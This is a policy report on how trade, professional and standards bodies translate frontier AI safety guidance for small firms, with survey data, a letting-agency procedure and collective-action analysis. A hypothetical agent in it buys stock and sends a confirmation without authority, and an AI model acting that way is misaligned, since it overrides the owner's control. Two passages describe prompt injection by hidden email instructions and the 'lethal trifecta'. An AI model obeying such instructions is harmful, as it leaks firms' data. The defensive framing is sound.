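# Industry associations as carriers of AI safety norms to small firms that deploy AI

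## Who are the small firms that deploy AI, and who advises them?

Most firms that use artificial intelligence (AI) pay for a chatbot or switch on an AI feature in software they already own, and nobody on staff is responsible for working out what could go wrong. The detailed thinking about AI safety happens at the companies that train the most capable models and among the governments and researchers who watch those companies. Industry associations offer to pass some of this thinking on to ordinary businesses. They turn safety norms, which are shared expectations about how to build and use AI without causing serious harm, into checklists, courses, codes and badges that these businesses can follow.

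Three kinds of body advise small firms that deploy AI. A trade association is a voluntary body of firms in one line of business that lobbies for its members and provides them with services. General groups, such as the UK's Federation of Small Businesses (FSB), do the same across all trades. A professional body's members are individual practitioners, such as lawyers or accountants. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writes technical or management standards by consensus. All of these bodies are intermediaries between the author of a rule and those meant to follow it. They interpret the rule, promote it or check that it is followed.

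### The last link in the chain

AI usually reaches a small firm through a chain of companies. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose models. A software supplier builds one of these models into a product, such as a bookkeeping package, a booking system or a chat window for a website. The deployer uses that product in its own work or services without having built the underlying model. Frontier guidance, meaning the safety principles, codes and frameworks that governments and companies originally wrote for frontier developers, enters at the top of this chain. The G7's Hiroshima principles are one example.

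Small firms often deal directly with a general-purpose AI assistant, with no supplier in between to set sensible defaults for their trade. In *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* (2026), a report from the small-business membership network Enterprise Nation, ChatGPT (55%) and Microsoft Copilot (22%) were the tools AI users most often reported using every day, well ahead of anything specialised. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found AI tools integrated with existing business systems at only 27% of the micro firms that use AI and 18% of the sole traders.

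In this report, a small firm has fewer than 50 employees and a micro firm fewer than 10. "SME" also includes medium firms, which have up to 249. According to the Enterprise Research Centre's *The State of Small Business Britain* (2026), 95% of the UK's 5.7 million businesses in 2025 were micro firms and 74% had no employees, so the typical small firm is one person. Kirsty Lockwood, an upholsterer in Mid-Wales, told Enterprise Nation, "I have to be an expert in everything."

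Guidance that assumes a firm has a compliance officer will not reach small firms without one. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* found that, among businesses that use AI, 56% of large firms had a formal written AI policy, compared with 8% of micro firms and 3% of sole traders, although a person working alone has less need of one. About 46% of businesses using AI knew of no regulatory guidance on AI. Among those that knew of some, slightly more disagreed than agreed that it was clear and easy to understand.

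### How many small firms use AI?

Published estimates of the share of small UK firms using AI differ by a factor of more than two. FSB reports that 55% use it, up from 20% in 2023, according to Caterer Licensee's *Trust Gap Threatens £42bn AI Opportunity, FSB says*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026), reports 28% for firms with up to nine employees. Enterprise Nation reports that 21% of SMEs use AI regularly. The three organisations asked different questions of different firms, so all three figures could be correct. Other surveys cover different firms again. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) studied firms in the British Chambers of Commerce network, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a figure from outside the UK.

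| Source | Fieldwork | Who answered | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB, in Caterer Licensee | Not given | Small firms | Current use | 55% |
| Bharier and colleagues | January to February 2026 | 668 firms, mostly SMEs | Current use of generic or bespoke tools | 54% |
| *UK Business Data Survey 2026* | October 2025 to January 2026 | 4,450 businesses of all sizes | Any use, including free tools | 41% of micro firms that handle digital data |
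| Enterprise Nation | May 2026 | 1,320 SME decision-makers, online panel | Any use; regular use | 39%; 21% |
| ONS | June 2026 | 38,637 businesses of all sizes | At least one technology from a list | 28% of firms with 0 to 9 employees |
| U.S. Census Bureau | December 2025 to May 2026 | National sample, all sizes | Use in any business function, past two weeks | 17 to 20% |

Reported AI use depends a good deal on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and then it switched to "in any business function". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared the old and new series and found that reported use in manufacturing more than doubled, rising by 7.5 percentage points. Actual use is unlikely to have grown that much in a few weeks. Estimates also depend on whether occasional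 use counts, since nearly half of the AI users in Enterprise Nation's figures use the technology only occasionally.

Survey figures also depend on who is sampled. FSB and the British Chambers of Commerce are both membership bodies, and their figures are nearly the same, far above the official ones. Bharier and colleagues reached firms through the chambers' membership and warn that their unweighted results do not represent UK SMEs in general. The federation's earlier AI report, *Redefining Intelligence* (Russell and Quist, 2024), also surveyed FSB members. Owners who join a business group and then answer its survey on AI are plausibly keener on AI than those who do neither. Such a difference is a selection effect, which existed before the owners joined but which a careless reader can mistake for an effect of membership. In an extreme case, Digitalisation World's *UK's small business leaders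 embrace AI for growth* reports that 98% of graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for ambitious small firms use AI.

AI use also rises with firm size. The ONS figure rises from 28% of the smallest firms to 49% of those with 250 or more employees. Enterprise Nation's rises from 34% of one-person firms to 68% of firms with 50 to 249 staff. An average for "SMEs" therefore describes neither the smallest nor the largest of them well. Weighting can make estimates differ further. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

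Survey estimates of AI use also depend on who answers. Interviewers for the UK government's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) asked for the person responsible for technology, so they could not detect staff who use AI tools without telling anyone. This hidden use may be large, since the ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used it. One-person firms have no staff whose use could be missed in this way.

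Based on the two official surveys, between 28% and 38% of micro firms probably use AI in some form, and perhaps one in five uses it regularly. The upper figure is adjusted from the 41% in the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, which covers only firms that handle digital data. Since 92% of micro firms do, the share of all micro firms is about 38%. The higher FSB figure is better read as describing the firms an association can reach.

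### Two ways for it to go wrong

In the best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that the customer could claim the discount after flying, but the airline's policy, set out elsewhere on the same website, did not allow this. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A British Columbia tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but a guesthouse whose chatbot wrongly offers free cancellation would face much the same dispute, without a legal department to handle it.

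Customer chatbots are still rare among small firms. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* found them at 4% of micro firms and 6% of firms with 10 to 49 employees, counting only firms that handle digital data. Personal agents are AI systems, often sold cheaply to consumers, that carry out tasks on their own through whatever accounts the user connects. They may be the likelier source of trouble because they need no website or installer.

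Suppose the owner of a two-person business selling heating parts links an AI agent to the firm's mailbox and payment card. A customer emails to ask if the firm could supply forty valves by Friday. The agent mistakes the question for an order, buys the valves and sends a confirmation from the owner's address. This can happen without an attack, because the agent can spend money and make promises with no one checking. A stranger could also cause harm deliberately by sending an email with hidden instructions to forward last month's invoices. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it works when an agent fails to distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads.

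It is hard to say how common such agents are in small firms. About 19% of the Goldman Sachs graduates said they used agentic AI, according to Digitalisation World, but these graduates are hardly typical. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) describes agentic AI as largely untapped among Australian SMEs. Both surveys date from March 2026 or earlier, and cheap agents have spread since, so current use is probably higher.

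In both cases, the owner has no plan for when something fails. Clark (2026), in *Trust gap threatens small business AI opportunities, FSB warns*, quotes the security consultant Keith Hickson on chatbot misinformation, exposed staff records and false reports at small firms. In Hickson's experience, there is often "no clear process to deal with it and no defined accountability".

### Who can prevent what

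The deployer could have prevented most of the damage in both examples. It decides which tasks to give an AI system, and could have kept the chatbot from answering questions about refunds. It controls what data the system receives, including which mailbox an agent can open. It can have a person check the output before a customer sees it. About half of Australian SMEs that use AI do this, according to Saadeldin. It can also set permissions so that an agent can draft a purchase but not complete it. These measures require no technical skill, but the firm has to know that they are available.

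Other risks are outside the deployer's control. Only the developer can decide what a model learns from and how training shapes its behaviour, protect the model against theft, or test before release whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. A café owner's careful use of a chatbot does not change what the model could help someone else do. The most a small deployer can do is choose between products, based on whatever information their developers publish.

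The line between developers' and deployers' responsibilities is somewhat blurred. Developers can make models less prone to error and harder to fool with hidden instructions, while deployers decide how much harm an error can do. Suppliers sit between them and set the defaults. FSB found that small firms worry about risks on both sides. Inaccurate answers, which a firm can catch by checking, worry 54% of them, while 38% cite a lack of transparency about how developers train their models, so the federation wants standard disclosures from developers. Lockwood, the upholsterer, draws the line much as a driver would, saying, "I rely on car companies to keep me safe."

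This division limits what anyone can fairly expect of association guidance. Much frontier guidance concerns training, model security and testing for dangerous capabilities, and a small firm that signs up to those parts is making commitments it cannot keep. The parts useful to small firms cover use, data, oversight and permissions.

### Whom the owner asks

G7 governments want sector and industry associations to help get more small firms to use AI. Their plan, *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists the associations' jobs as pooling resources, building awareness, and running shared training and peer networks. The governments also endorse secure and responsible AI as a principle in the blueprint, but the list does not include checking whether members use AI safely.

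Small firms tend to seek technology advice from other sources before industry bodies. When Enterprise Nation asked SMEs where they would turn for such advice, 64% named accountants, bookkeepers or business advisers, 56% online search, 36% industry bodies and 22% government sources. Enterprise Nation produced the report with Google, Sage, Dell and Square, which all sell to small firms, but the ranking does not obviously benefit any of them. Safety norms might also reach small firms indirectly through their accountants, since many accountants answer to a professional body even though their clients do not. It is unclear how much of the 64% this covers, because anyone in the UK may trade as an accountant and the category includes other advisers.

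The three kinds of body differ most in what they can do to someone who ignores them. A trade association gets most of its income from subscriptions, often supplemented by events and sponsorship. It can run an industry self-regulation scheme, in which firms bind themselves to a common code of conduct. It can expel a firm that breaks the code, but the firm can keep trading. An association that wants more certainty can require a third-party audit, a check by an organisation independent of both the firm and the association, but somebody has to pay for the audit, and members who object to the cost can leave.

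Professional bodies get most of their income from practitioners' fees and examinations. In some professions they can fine or suspend members or withdraw their right to practise, so their advice on AI carries more weight than any trade association's. But they have authority only over individual practitioners, and most small firms employ nobody who belongs to one.

Standards bodies get their money from membership fees and sales of their standards, and in some countries also from public funds. Small firms are usually not members, so the bodies cannot discipline them. A firm has to follow a standard only when a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it.

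Guidance from industry associations could be effective, captured or symbolic. It is effective if it leads small firms to use AI more safely than they would have on their own. It is captured if those who fund or dominate an association shape the guidance to suit themselves, at the expense of the firms and the public the association claims to serve. It is symbolic if firms adopt the outward form of the guidance, such as a policy or a badge, without changing how they use AI.

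## What becomes of frontier guidance when it is rewritten for a small firm?

The G7's Hiroshima principles make a good test case because the same governments wrote them for frontier developers and later backed a version for small firms. Comparing the two texts shows which demands remain in the small-firm version.

### From principles for developers to a toolkit

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 to discuss the risks and opportunities of generative AI. That October its leaders agreed 11 guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The longer *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out what developers should do under each principle. Both documents are voluntary and cover testing before release, monitoring afterwards, public reporting, security, labels for AI-generated content, research,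 technical standards and data protection.

From the start, the G7 wrote that the principles should apply to all AI actors, not just developers, "when and as applicable". Its later *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* repeats the 11 headings for this wider audience. The G7 acknowledges there that only developers can carry out some elements, but does not specify which. It also adds a 12th principle, on improving digital literacy and training, which any firm could follow. The AI Guidelines for Business from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and its economy ministry go further in sorting duties by role. They have separate parts for developers, providers and business users, so a firm can turn straight to its own.

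Canada's industry department, ISED, prepared the *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* under the country's 2025 G7 presidency. Its intended readers include micro firms. ISED drew on a virtual workshop on 24 July 2025 and a follow-up survey, which attracted more than 260 participants from 26 countries. They came from governments, companies of all sizes, non-profits and universities, but ISED does not say how many were small firms. People who make time for a G7 workshop on trustworthy AI are unlikely to resemble the typical SME owner, who works alone. ISED also does not report testing the advice in any firm.

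Workshop participants frequently named principles 1, 2 and 10 as the hardest for SMEs to apply, and ISED wrote its advice around those. Participants said that firms understood AI poorly, had trouble working out which risks matter most, and lacked technical expertise. ISED does not match these obstacles to particular principles, but they probably make principles 1 and 2 hard because those call for technical testing and monitoring, and principle 10 hard because it calls for time on standards committees. Participants were probably choosing only among the principles they considered relevant. Principle 6, which covers the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), did not make the list, even though a firm with no model of its own cannot apply it at all.

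### The three principles, before and after

Principle 1 mentions red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails.

| Principle | What the G7 asks of developers | What ISED advises small deployers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manage risks across the AI lifecycle | Run internal and independent outside tests, including red-teaming, at several points before and after release. Keep records of datasets and design decisions. | Think about what could go wrong before using a tool, and whether AI suits the task. For riskier tasks, consider buying from a trusted supplier that has reduced the risks, for example by testing the system or providing a manual. |
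| 2. Find and fix problems after release | Monitor for flaws, incidents and misuse. Help outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying bounties. Keep records of incidents. | For riskier uses, watch for errors and misuse and act promptly. Check a chatbot's answers, and contact its developer if they are systematically wrong. |
| 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | Work with standards bodies on watermarking, testing methods, cybersecurity and public reporting. Use standards where appropriate. | Adopt recognised standards, choose suppliers whose products conform to them, and look for chances to join the discussions. |

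Principle 1 changes the most. Under the code, developers commit to paying attention to severe dangers when they test, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and events whose effects spread across an entire city. ISED asks a small firm only to think about risk and, where the risk is "elevated", to buy carefully. Most of this reduction is sensible, since a small firm cannot test for such dangers. But ISED does not define "elevated", so the owner has to decide when thinking about risk is no longer enough, and workshop participants said SMEs find that kind of judgement difficult.

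Principle 2 is best preserved, partly because the original already covered use as well as development. An owner with no technical training can follow ISED's advice on chatbots by reading the transcripts. However, the G7 also encourages organisations to record incidents and to give outsiders a way to report problems. ISED reprints these suggestions with the original principles at the end of the toolkit, but leaves them out of its advice to small firms. A small firm could record incidents in a spreadsheet and take reports by email. Without a record, the owner will find it hard to tell whether a chatbot is systematically wrong or has made one mistake.

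Under principle 10, a small firm's role mostly changes from writing standards to using them to choose what it buys. Using them this way is hard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that ISED recommends, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a supplier's certificate does not show that its chatbot gives correct answers.

### What moves to the supplier and what disappears

The rewritten guidance leaves testing and most technical repairs to the supplier. Suppliers and developers are better placed to do this work, but this protects a small firm only if it can tell a careful supplier from a careless one. ISED suggests consulting a list of pre-qualified AI suppliers that the Canadian government compiled for public procurement, but suppliers that can satisfy a government department may not sell anything a small firm such as a café needs. ISED also recommends the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools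 & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* for finding trustworthy providers, but the OECD states there that it has not vetted or endorsed the entries.

The supplier may not have the answers either. A company that builds a booking assistant on a frontier developer's model has probably not red-teamed that model, and can only pass on what the developer publishes. For a firm that uses ChatGPT directly, choosing a trusted supplier means choosing between frontier developers, and the owner would need to know how their models differ in safety.

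ISED gives no specific advice on the other eight principles. Small deployers lose little because it leaves out research priorities and the protection of model weights. But in principle 7 the G7 encourages labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and any firm with a chatbot could add one. Principle 11 covers personal data, which clearly matters to a firm whose staff paste customers' emails into an AI assistant. ISED also leaves out the 12th principle, on training. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* counts the principles for all AI actors as part of the Hiroshima framework, but ISED worked from the version for developers. ISED concentrated on the principles that SMEs find hardest, so it gave no advice on some of the easiest steps a deployer can take.

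For further help, ISED points to 14 other resources, including a Council of Europe method for assessing effects on human rights, a database of national AI policies, and the public reports that organisations file on how they follow the Hiroshima code. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a web page from the policy research group CAIDP, lists organisations that filed the first reports in April 2025. Most are technology and telecoms companies, such as Google and SoftBank, although Fayston Preparatory School also filed one. A small firm could in principle learn from these reports how others manage risk, but an owner who lacks the expertise to apply the principles is unlikely to gain it from a report such as Google's.

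Trade associations could fill some of this gap. In the G7's *Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), ministers support toolkits for SMEs that draw on the Hiroshima process, and count chambers of commerce and sector associations among the "trusted intermediaries" that could guide SMEs. ISED's own examples are general, such as managing schedules, organising orders and answering customers, so somebody who knows catering or property has to work out what can go wrong in those trades.

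### Two translations with other starting points

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University starts with the firm's situation instead of the developer's duties. Its researchers acknowledge that most AI guidance assumes abundant resources and that their own earlier, more comprehensive advice is probably too burdensome for SMEs. They propose that a firm first assess whether it is ready for AI, write rules for staff who use AI tools on their own initiative, choose a suitable task, limit what the system can do, and then decide which protections matter most.

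Two of these steps have no real counterpart in ISED's toolkit. CSET tells firms that waiting can be the right decision, and cites early research suggesting that small businesses gain from letting others go first. It also assumes that staff already use AI, whatever the owner has decided, citing a 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 80% of AI users at SMEs brought their own tools to work. A firm can address this with an acceptable-use policy, which it can write in an afternoon.

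CSET's most useful advice for a small firm is probably to limit an AI system to the data it needs and the actions its task requires. Security specialists call this least privilege. It reduces the damage from a failure even if nobody at the firm understands why the failure happened.

CSET asks more of firms on testing than ISED does. It wants them to verify the supplier's claims by testing the model "under realistic and stressed conditions", and to check for bias. It also recommends that they consult their lawyers about data and consider using outside experts for the tests. A company with 200 employees could probably do all of this. A firm of 12 can try out realistic questions, but it has no lawyers and would struggle to design a test for bias.

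Canada's national standard contains a fixed set of requirements that an outsider can check, which neither ISED nor CSET provides. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Ethical Design and Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small and Medium Organizations* (2024), also known as CAN/DGSI 101:2025, sets minimum requirements for organisations that typically have fewer than 500 employees, ten times this report's limit for a small firm. The institute aligned the standard with the OECD's AI principles, a Canadian government directive on automated decisions and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The original version predates the Hiroshima process. A council of chief information officers consulted more than 100 experts over a year to produce it, according to Global Government Forum's *Canadian CIO group publishes national AI standard* (2019).

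Following the standard need not cost much. The Digital Governance Council (2024), the non-profit that runs the institute, lets anyone download its standards for free. It also sells reviews and audits for $250 to $750 (Digital Governance Council, *AIReady Validation and Verification to CAN/DGSI 101*). A firm that passes receives a statement and a trustmark. This is cheap for an outside check, but at that price an auditor can hardly spend more than a few hours on each firm. The council is independent of the firms it audits, but it has an interest in the success of its own standard.

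It is hard to tell how many organisations use CAN/DGSI 101. The OECD catalogue's entry for it lists no use cases, but this is weak evidence of low use, since a firm gains little by submitting one. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Work Program* (2026) lists the standard as under maintenance since June 2026, about 18 months after publication. Firms that built their procedures on it may soon need to compare them with a new edition.

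The standard covers tools from outside suppliers that an organisation deploys "for internal use". That clearly includes an assistant that helps staff draft letters, but it may not include a chatbot that answers the public, even though the chatbot's wrong answers could do more harm.

### What the frontier developers' own association publishes

Frontier developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member companies fund it through fees and their representatives make up its board. Unlike most trade associations, it does not lobby, although it responds to government consultations. A small firm could not join, because the Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

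Most of the Frontier Model Forum's work is of no direct use to small firms. The forum's *Publications* lists 24 briefs, technical reports and research updates from October 2023 to July 2026. Most concern biological, cyber or nuclear risks, methods for testing models, or the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

The clearest exception is the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), which divides responsibility for agents among developers, deployers, users and others. It advises deployers to run agents in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), give them only the access they need (least privilege), monitor for unusual behaviour, check inputs and outputs, and keep logs where appropriate. Apart from least privilege, these measures mostly require technical staff. The forum also uses "deployer" more narrowly than this report does, to mean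 an organisation that provides an agent to other people, so an owner who connects a bought-in agent to the firm's own mailbox would be a "user". The forum recognises that users need help to manage agents safely and that guidance should fit each actor, but it does not provide a version for small businesses.

Even so, the brief contains one rule that any owner could follow. An agent is especially risky when it can see private data, read material from strangers and send information out. This combination, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", gives an attacker who uses prompt injection data to steal and a way to get it out. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to forbid any agent from having all three abilities at once, at least for riskier uses. An owner could, for example, let an agent read the firm's mail and draft replies but block it from sending anything. The restriction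 makes the agent less useful, and a person has to send each reply. The Forum also warns that people may click through approvals without reading them, which gives only the illusion of oversight.

### A letting agency writes its one page

A letting agency with 12 staff that manages rented homes for landlords, for example, might buy a chatbot from a software supplier to answer tenants' questions on its website. The most likely harms are mundane. The chatbot might give the wrong notice period, reveal one tenant's phone number to another, or respond to a report of a gas leak by offering an appointment days later.

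The director combines the guidance above into a one-page procedure. The hours below are rough estimates of staff time. Most of the initial effort goes into making decisions and writing them down. The same is true in cybersecurity, where the Government of Canada's *How to meet Level 1 cyber security certification requirements* estimates that a self-assessment takes under an hour if the firm already knows the standards and has reviewed its policies.

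| Task | Who | Staff hours | Expertise the agency lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List what the chatbot may answer and what it must pass to staff, such as deposits, notice periods and emergencies | Director and lettings manager | 2 | None |
| Ask the supplier which model it uses, what tests it ran, which standards it meets and who fixes errors | Office manager | 2 | Judging the supplier's answers |
| Read the supplier's terms on tenants' data | Director | 3 | Data protection law |
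| Block the chatbot from tenant files and the agency's email | Office manager, with the supplier | 1 | Confirming that the block works |
| Try 30 questions, including a gas leak at night and a request for another tenant's number | Two lettings staff | 4 | Testing for manipulation and bias |
| Label the chatbot as AI, and display emergency and office phone numbers | Office manager | 1 | None |
| Write a short rule on staff's own use of AI and brief everyone for half an hour | Director | 7 | None |
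| Read 20 conversations a week and record any errors | Lettings assistant | 26 a year | None |
| Repeat half the test questions every six months | Two lettings staff | 4 a year | Testing for manipulation and bias |
| After a serious error, contact the tenant, switch off the topic and tell the supplier | Director | As needed | Finding the cause |

Setup takes about 20 hours and upkeep about 30 hours a year. The first year therefore takes about 50 hours, or a little over a week of one person's time, which an agency of this size can probably spare. The weekly reading accounts for more than half of the total, and it is the task staff are most likely to drop once the chatbot has worked well for a month.

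Blocking the chatbot's access to tenant files probably achieves the most for the time it takes. Anyone can type into the chatbot and get a reply, so it already reads material from strangers and sends information out. Blocking access removes the private data it could send. But the chatbot can then no longer tell tenants when the plumber is coming, which may be what they most want to know.

Six of the ten tasks require expertise that the agency lacks, and ISED would leave most of those six largely to a trusted supplier. The office manager can ask what tests the supplier ran, but cannot easily tell whether a confident answer is a good one.

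Training fills only part of this gap. Amii's *AI Ethics 2*, a course from one of Canada's national AI institutes, costs 600 Canadian dollars for a three-hour live class and self-guided study. It covers how to make AI systems explainable and how to write an ethical framework, neither of which would help the director much with a supplier's data terms. The Digital Governance Council's advisory panel comes closer to meeting the agency's needs. According to Lexpert's *Digital Governance Council panel now covers AI ethics impact and data governance*, an SME can get tailored advice from the panel, but it must first write and submit an assessment of its own AI project.

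A trade association could do much of the expert work once for all its members. Suppose each of its 500 member agencies spends 10 hours on the four set-up tasks that require expertise it lacks. Together they spend 5,000 hours, and many do the work badly. If the members use ten chatbot products in total, the association could pay a lawyer and a security tester to spend 50 hours on each product, or 500 hours in all. Each agency would still have to check its own settings and read its own conversations. The association would have to repeat its reviews as the products change and tell members when a product fails, even if the supplier sponsors its annual conference.

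## Why would a small firm do what its trade association recommends?

Even if its trade association reviews every chatbot, a letting agency still has to read its own chatbot's conversations, and nobody outside the agency would notice if it stopped. According to the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, most firms in this position will leave the effort to others unless somebody watches and punishes them. Under institutional theory, a rival account developed by sociologists, peer pressure, shared professional norms and imitation can be enough to make firms do the work.

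### The free-rider problem

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest do not necessarily act on it, contrary to a view then common in the social sciences. Suppose tenants come to trust letting agents in general when agents use AI carefully. Every agency benefits, including those that did nothing to earn the trust. An agency that cares only about its own profit will therefore free-ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving the effort to others. Because every agency can reason this way, the trust never builds up, even though they all want it. Olson argued that a large group can escape this problem only through coercion or a separate reward for those who contribute.

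Small groups are sometimes better at securing a shared benefit, because one member may gain enough from it to pay most of the cost itself. Olson used this to explain why industries with a few large companies organise so easily. Of 421 US trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Cafés and letting agents are far more numerous, and few are big enough to pay for everyone else.

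Larger groups need to offer services that only members can get. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with its journal and with help in defending malpractice suits, and many trade associations offered credit references, debt collection and technical advice. Such services give a small firm a reason to join an association but not to follow its code, because a member that pays its subscription usually gets them even if it ignores the code. An association could change this by reserving some help, such as legal advice after a chatbot error, for members that follow the code.

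### A worked example with 100 firms

Suppose an association has 100 members and following its AI code costs each of them £2,000 a year, the equivalent of the letting agency's 50 hours of work at £40 an hour. Each firm that follows the code improves the reputation of the whole membership, which is worth £30 a year to every member, including that firm. If *k* other firms follow the code, a firm that also follows it ends up with £30 × (*k* + 1) − £2,000, while a firm that ignores it gets £30 × *k*.

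| Other firms following the code | Result for a firm that follows it | Result for a firm that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −£1,970 | £0 |
| 50 | −£470 | £1,500 |
| 99 | £1,000 | £2,970 |

A firm is £1,970 better off if it ignores the code, whatever the others do. If every firm therefore ignores it, none gains anything, although each would have gained £1,000 if all had followed it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains, collective action has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

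A penalty can make compliance worthwhile for a firm only if the chance of catching a defaulter, multiplied by what the defaulter then loses, is at least £1,970. Expulsion must therefore cost a firm at least £3,940 if the association catches half of all defaulters, and at least £19,700 if it catches one in ten.

The association might be able to afford to catch half of them. If an audit costs £500 and always detects a breach, it could audit 50 firms a year for £25,000, or £250 per member. If everyone then complied, each firm would still be £750 better off than with no code. Making expulsion costly enough is harder. An expelled letting agency still benefits from tenants' trust in letting agents, so it loses only the association's services. If those are worth £500 a year more than the subscription, the agency would have to stay out for almost eight years to lose £3,940.

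Customers can impose a larger loss. Suppose a landlord insists that its letting agent follow the code, and the contract brings the agent £10,000 of profit. A 20% chance of detection is then enough to make compliance worthwhile, because the expected loss of £2,000 is slightly more than the £1,970 that the agent saves by not complying.

An association can also make its code cheaper to follow by providing ready-made test questions and reviews of common products. If these cut the cost from £2,000 to £500, a firm saves only £470 by defaulting. With a 50% chance of detection, expulsion would then have to cost the firm £940 to deter it, about a quarter of the original figure. Lowering the cost of compliance is probably the most practical option for an association that dislikes punishing its members.

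The example leaves out differences in firm size and owners' motives other than money. It also assumes that the firm itself gains almost nothing from using AI carefully, but avoiding one expensive chatbot error might recover the whole £2,000. Owners who expect this will follow the code without pressure, but those who have never had such an error may underestimate the risk.

### Why associations rarely punish

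A firm that dislikes a penalty can resign. It then loses its membership, which is the most it would have lost by being expelled, so the association cannot credibly threaten anything worse.

Punishment also costs the association money. Subscriptions pay its staff, and if 20 of the 100 firms ignore the code and each pays £400 a year, expelling them all would cost it £8,000 a year. Other members may worry that they are next. The people who decide on penalties are often members themselves, and may be reluctant to expel someone they have known for years. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the US chemical industry's association had never expelled a member for failing to meet its code, although its stated policy allowed this.

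Competition law limits how members can jointly punish a firm that doesn't comply. In some New England lobster-fishing communities, people cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. Businesses cannot legally destroy a rival's property, and *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) points out that US antitrust law also stops them from jointly boycotting a competitor or raising its prices. Fines would probably concern regulators too. Members of a trade association usually compete with one another, and they could use "safety" as an excuse to drive out a cheaper rival. UK and EU law also restricts agreements between competitors that harm competition.

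An association can usually expel a member for breaking clear rules, provided that it applies them fairly. The threat of expulsion would work best where a firm can hardly trade without being a member, but the legal risk is also greatest there, because expulsion could shut the firm out of the market.

Some associations involve outsiders in enforcement. *Trade Associations and the Growing Role of Industry Self-Regulation*, by BBB National Programs, describes a US debt-collection association whose certification programme has an appeal board that includes two BBB National Programs leaders. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in promoting them. An outside panel makes it easier to judge a fellow member and harder for a firm that breaks the rules to claim that competitors ganged up on it, though the firm can still resign from the association.

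### The association as a go-between

The association's difficulty with punishment matters less if somebody else does the checking. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between a rule-maker, an intermediary and a target. For the Canadian toolkit, the rule-maker would be ISED, the intermediary a trade association that passes the advice on, and the target a letting agency. A rule-maker uses an intermediary because the intermediary has something it lacks, such as expertise, independence, contact with the firms or legitimacy in their eyes.

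A trade association has contact with its members, knows their trade, and can report back when a rule does not suit small firms. But it has little independence, because the firms that are supposed to follow the rule own and fund the association. Under the model, this is a reason to split the work. The association would explain the rules and help firms apply them, while a separate body, such as an auditor, would check the results. However, a firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

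### Pressure without punishment

Organisations in the same field often become similar even when nobody orders them to. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), attribute this to three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from others that an organisation depends on, and can be informal. Normative pressure comes from shared training and professional standards. Mimetic pressure is the tendency to copy others when unsure what to do.

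King and Lenox explain how coercion, norms and imitation might each work inside a trade association. The association can apply informal coercion by publishing the names of members that fall short, or by showing their results to other chief executives at a private meeting. It can spread norms through its code, so that managers come to see the required practices as part of running a respectable business. Members can also learn at workshops what works for others and copy it. Any of these could lead an owner to start reading chatbot transcripts, even without a formal penalty.

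Shame and shared norms both depend on regular contact. The chemical association had about 180 member firms and held thousands of meetings and other forums a year. An upholsterer who works alone and knows their trade association mainly through its newsletter has nobody to feel embarrassed in front of. This kind of pressure probably won't affect many one-person firms.

Imitation is more promising for AI, because few owners know what good practice looks like and copying a respected competitor saves time. However, firms can copy only what they can see. A letting agent can find a competitor's AI policy on its website, but cannot see whether anyone there reads the chatbot's transcripts. Firms may therefore copy the policy without the checks, which is one form of symbolic adoption. DiMaggio and Powell explain why organisations become similar, but similar organisations are not necessarily safer.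 If the most successful agency in town lets its chatbot answer questions about deposits unchecked, others may do the same.

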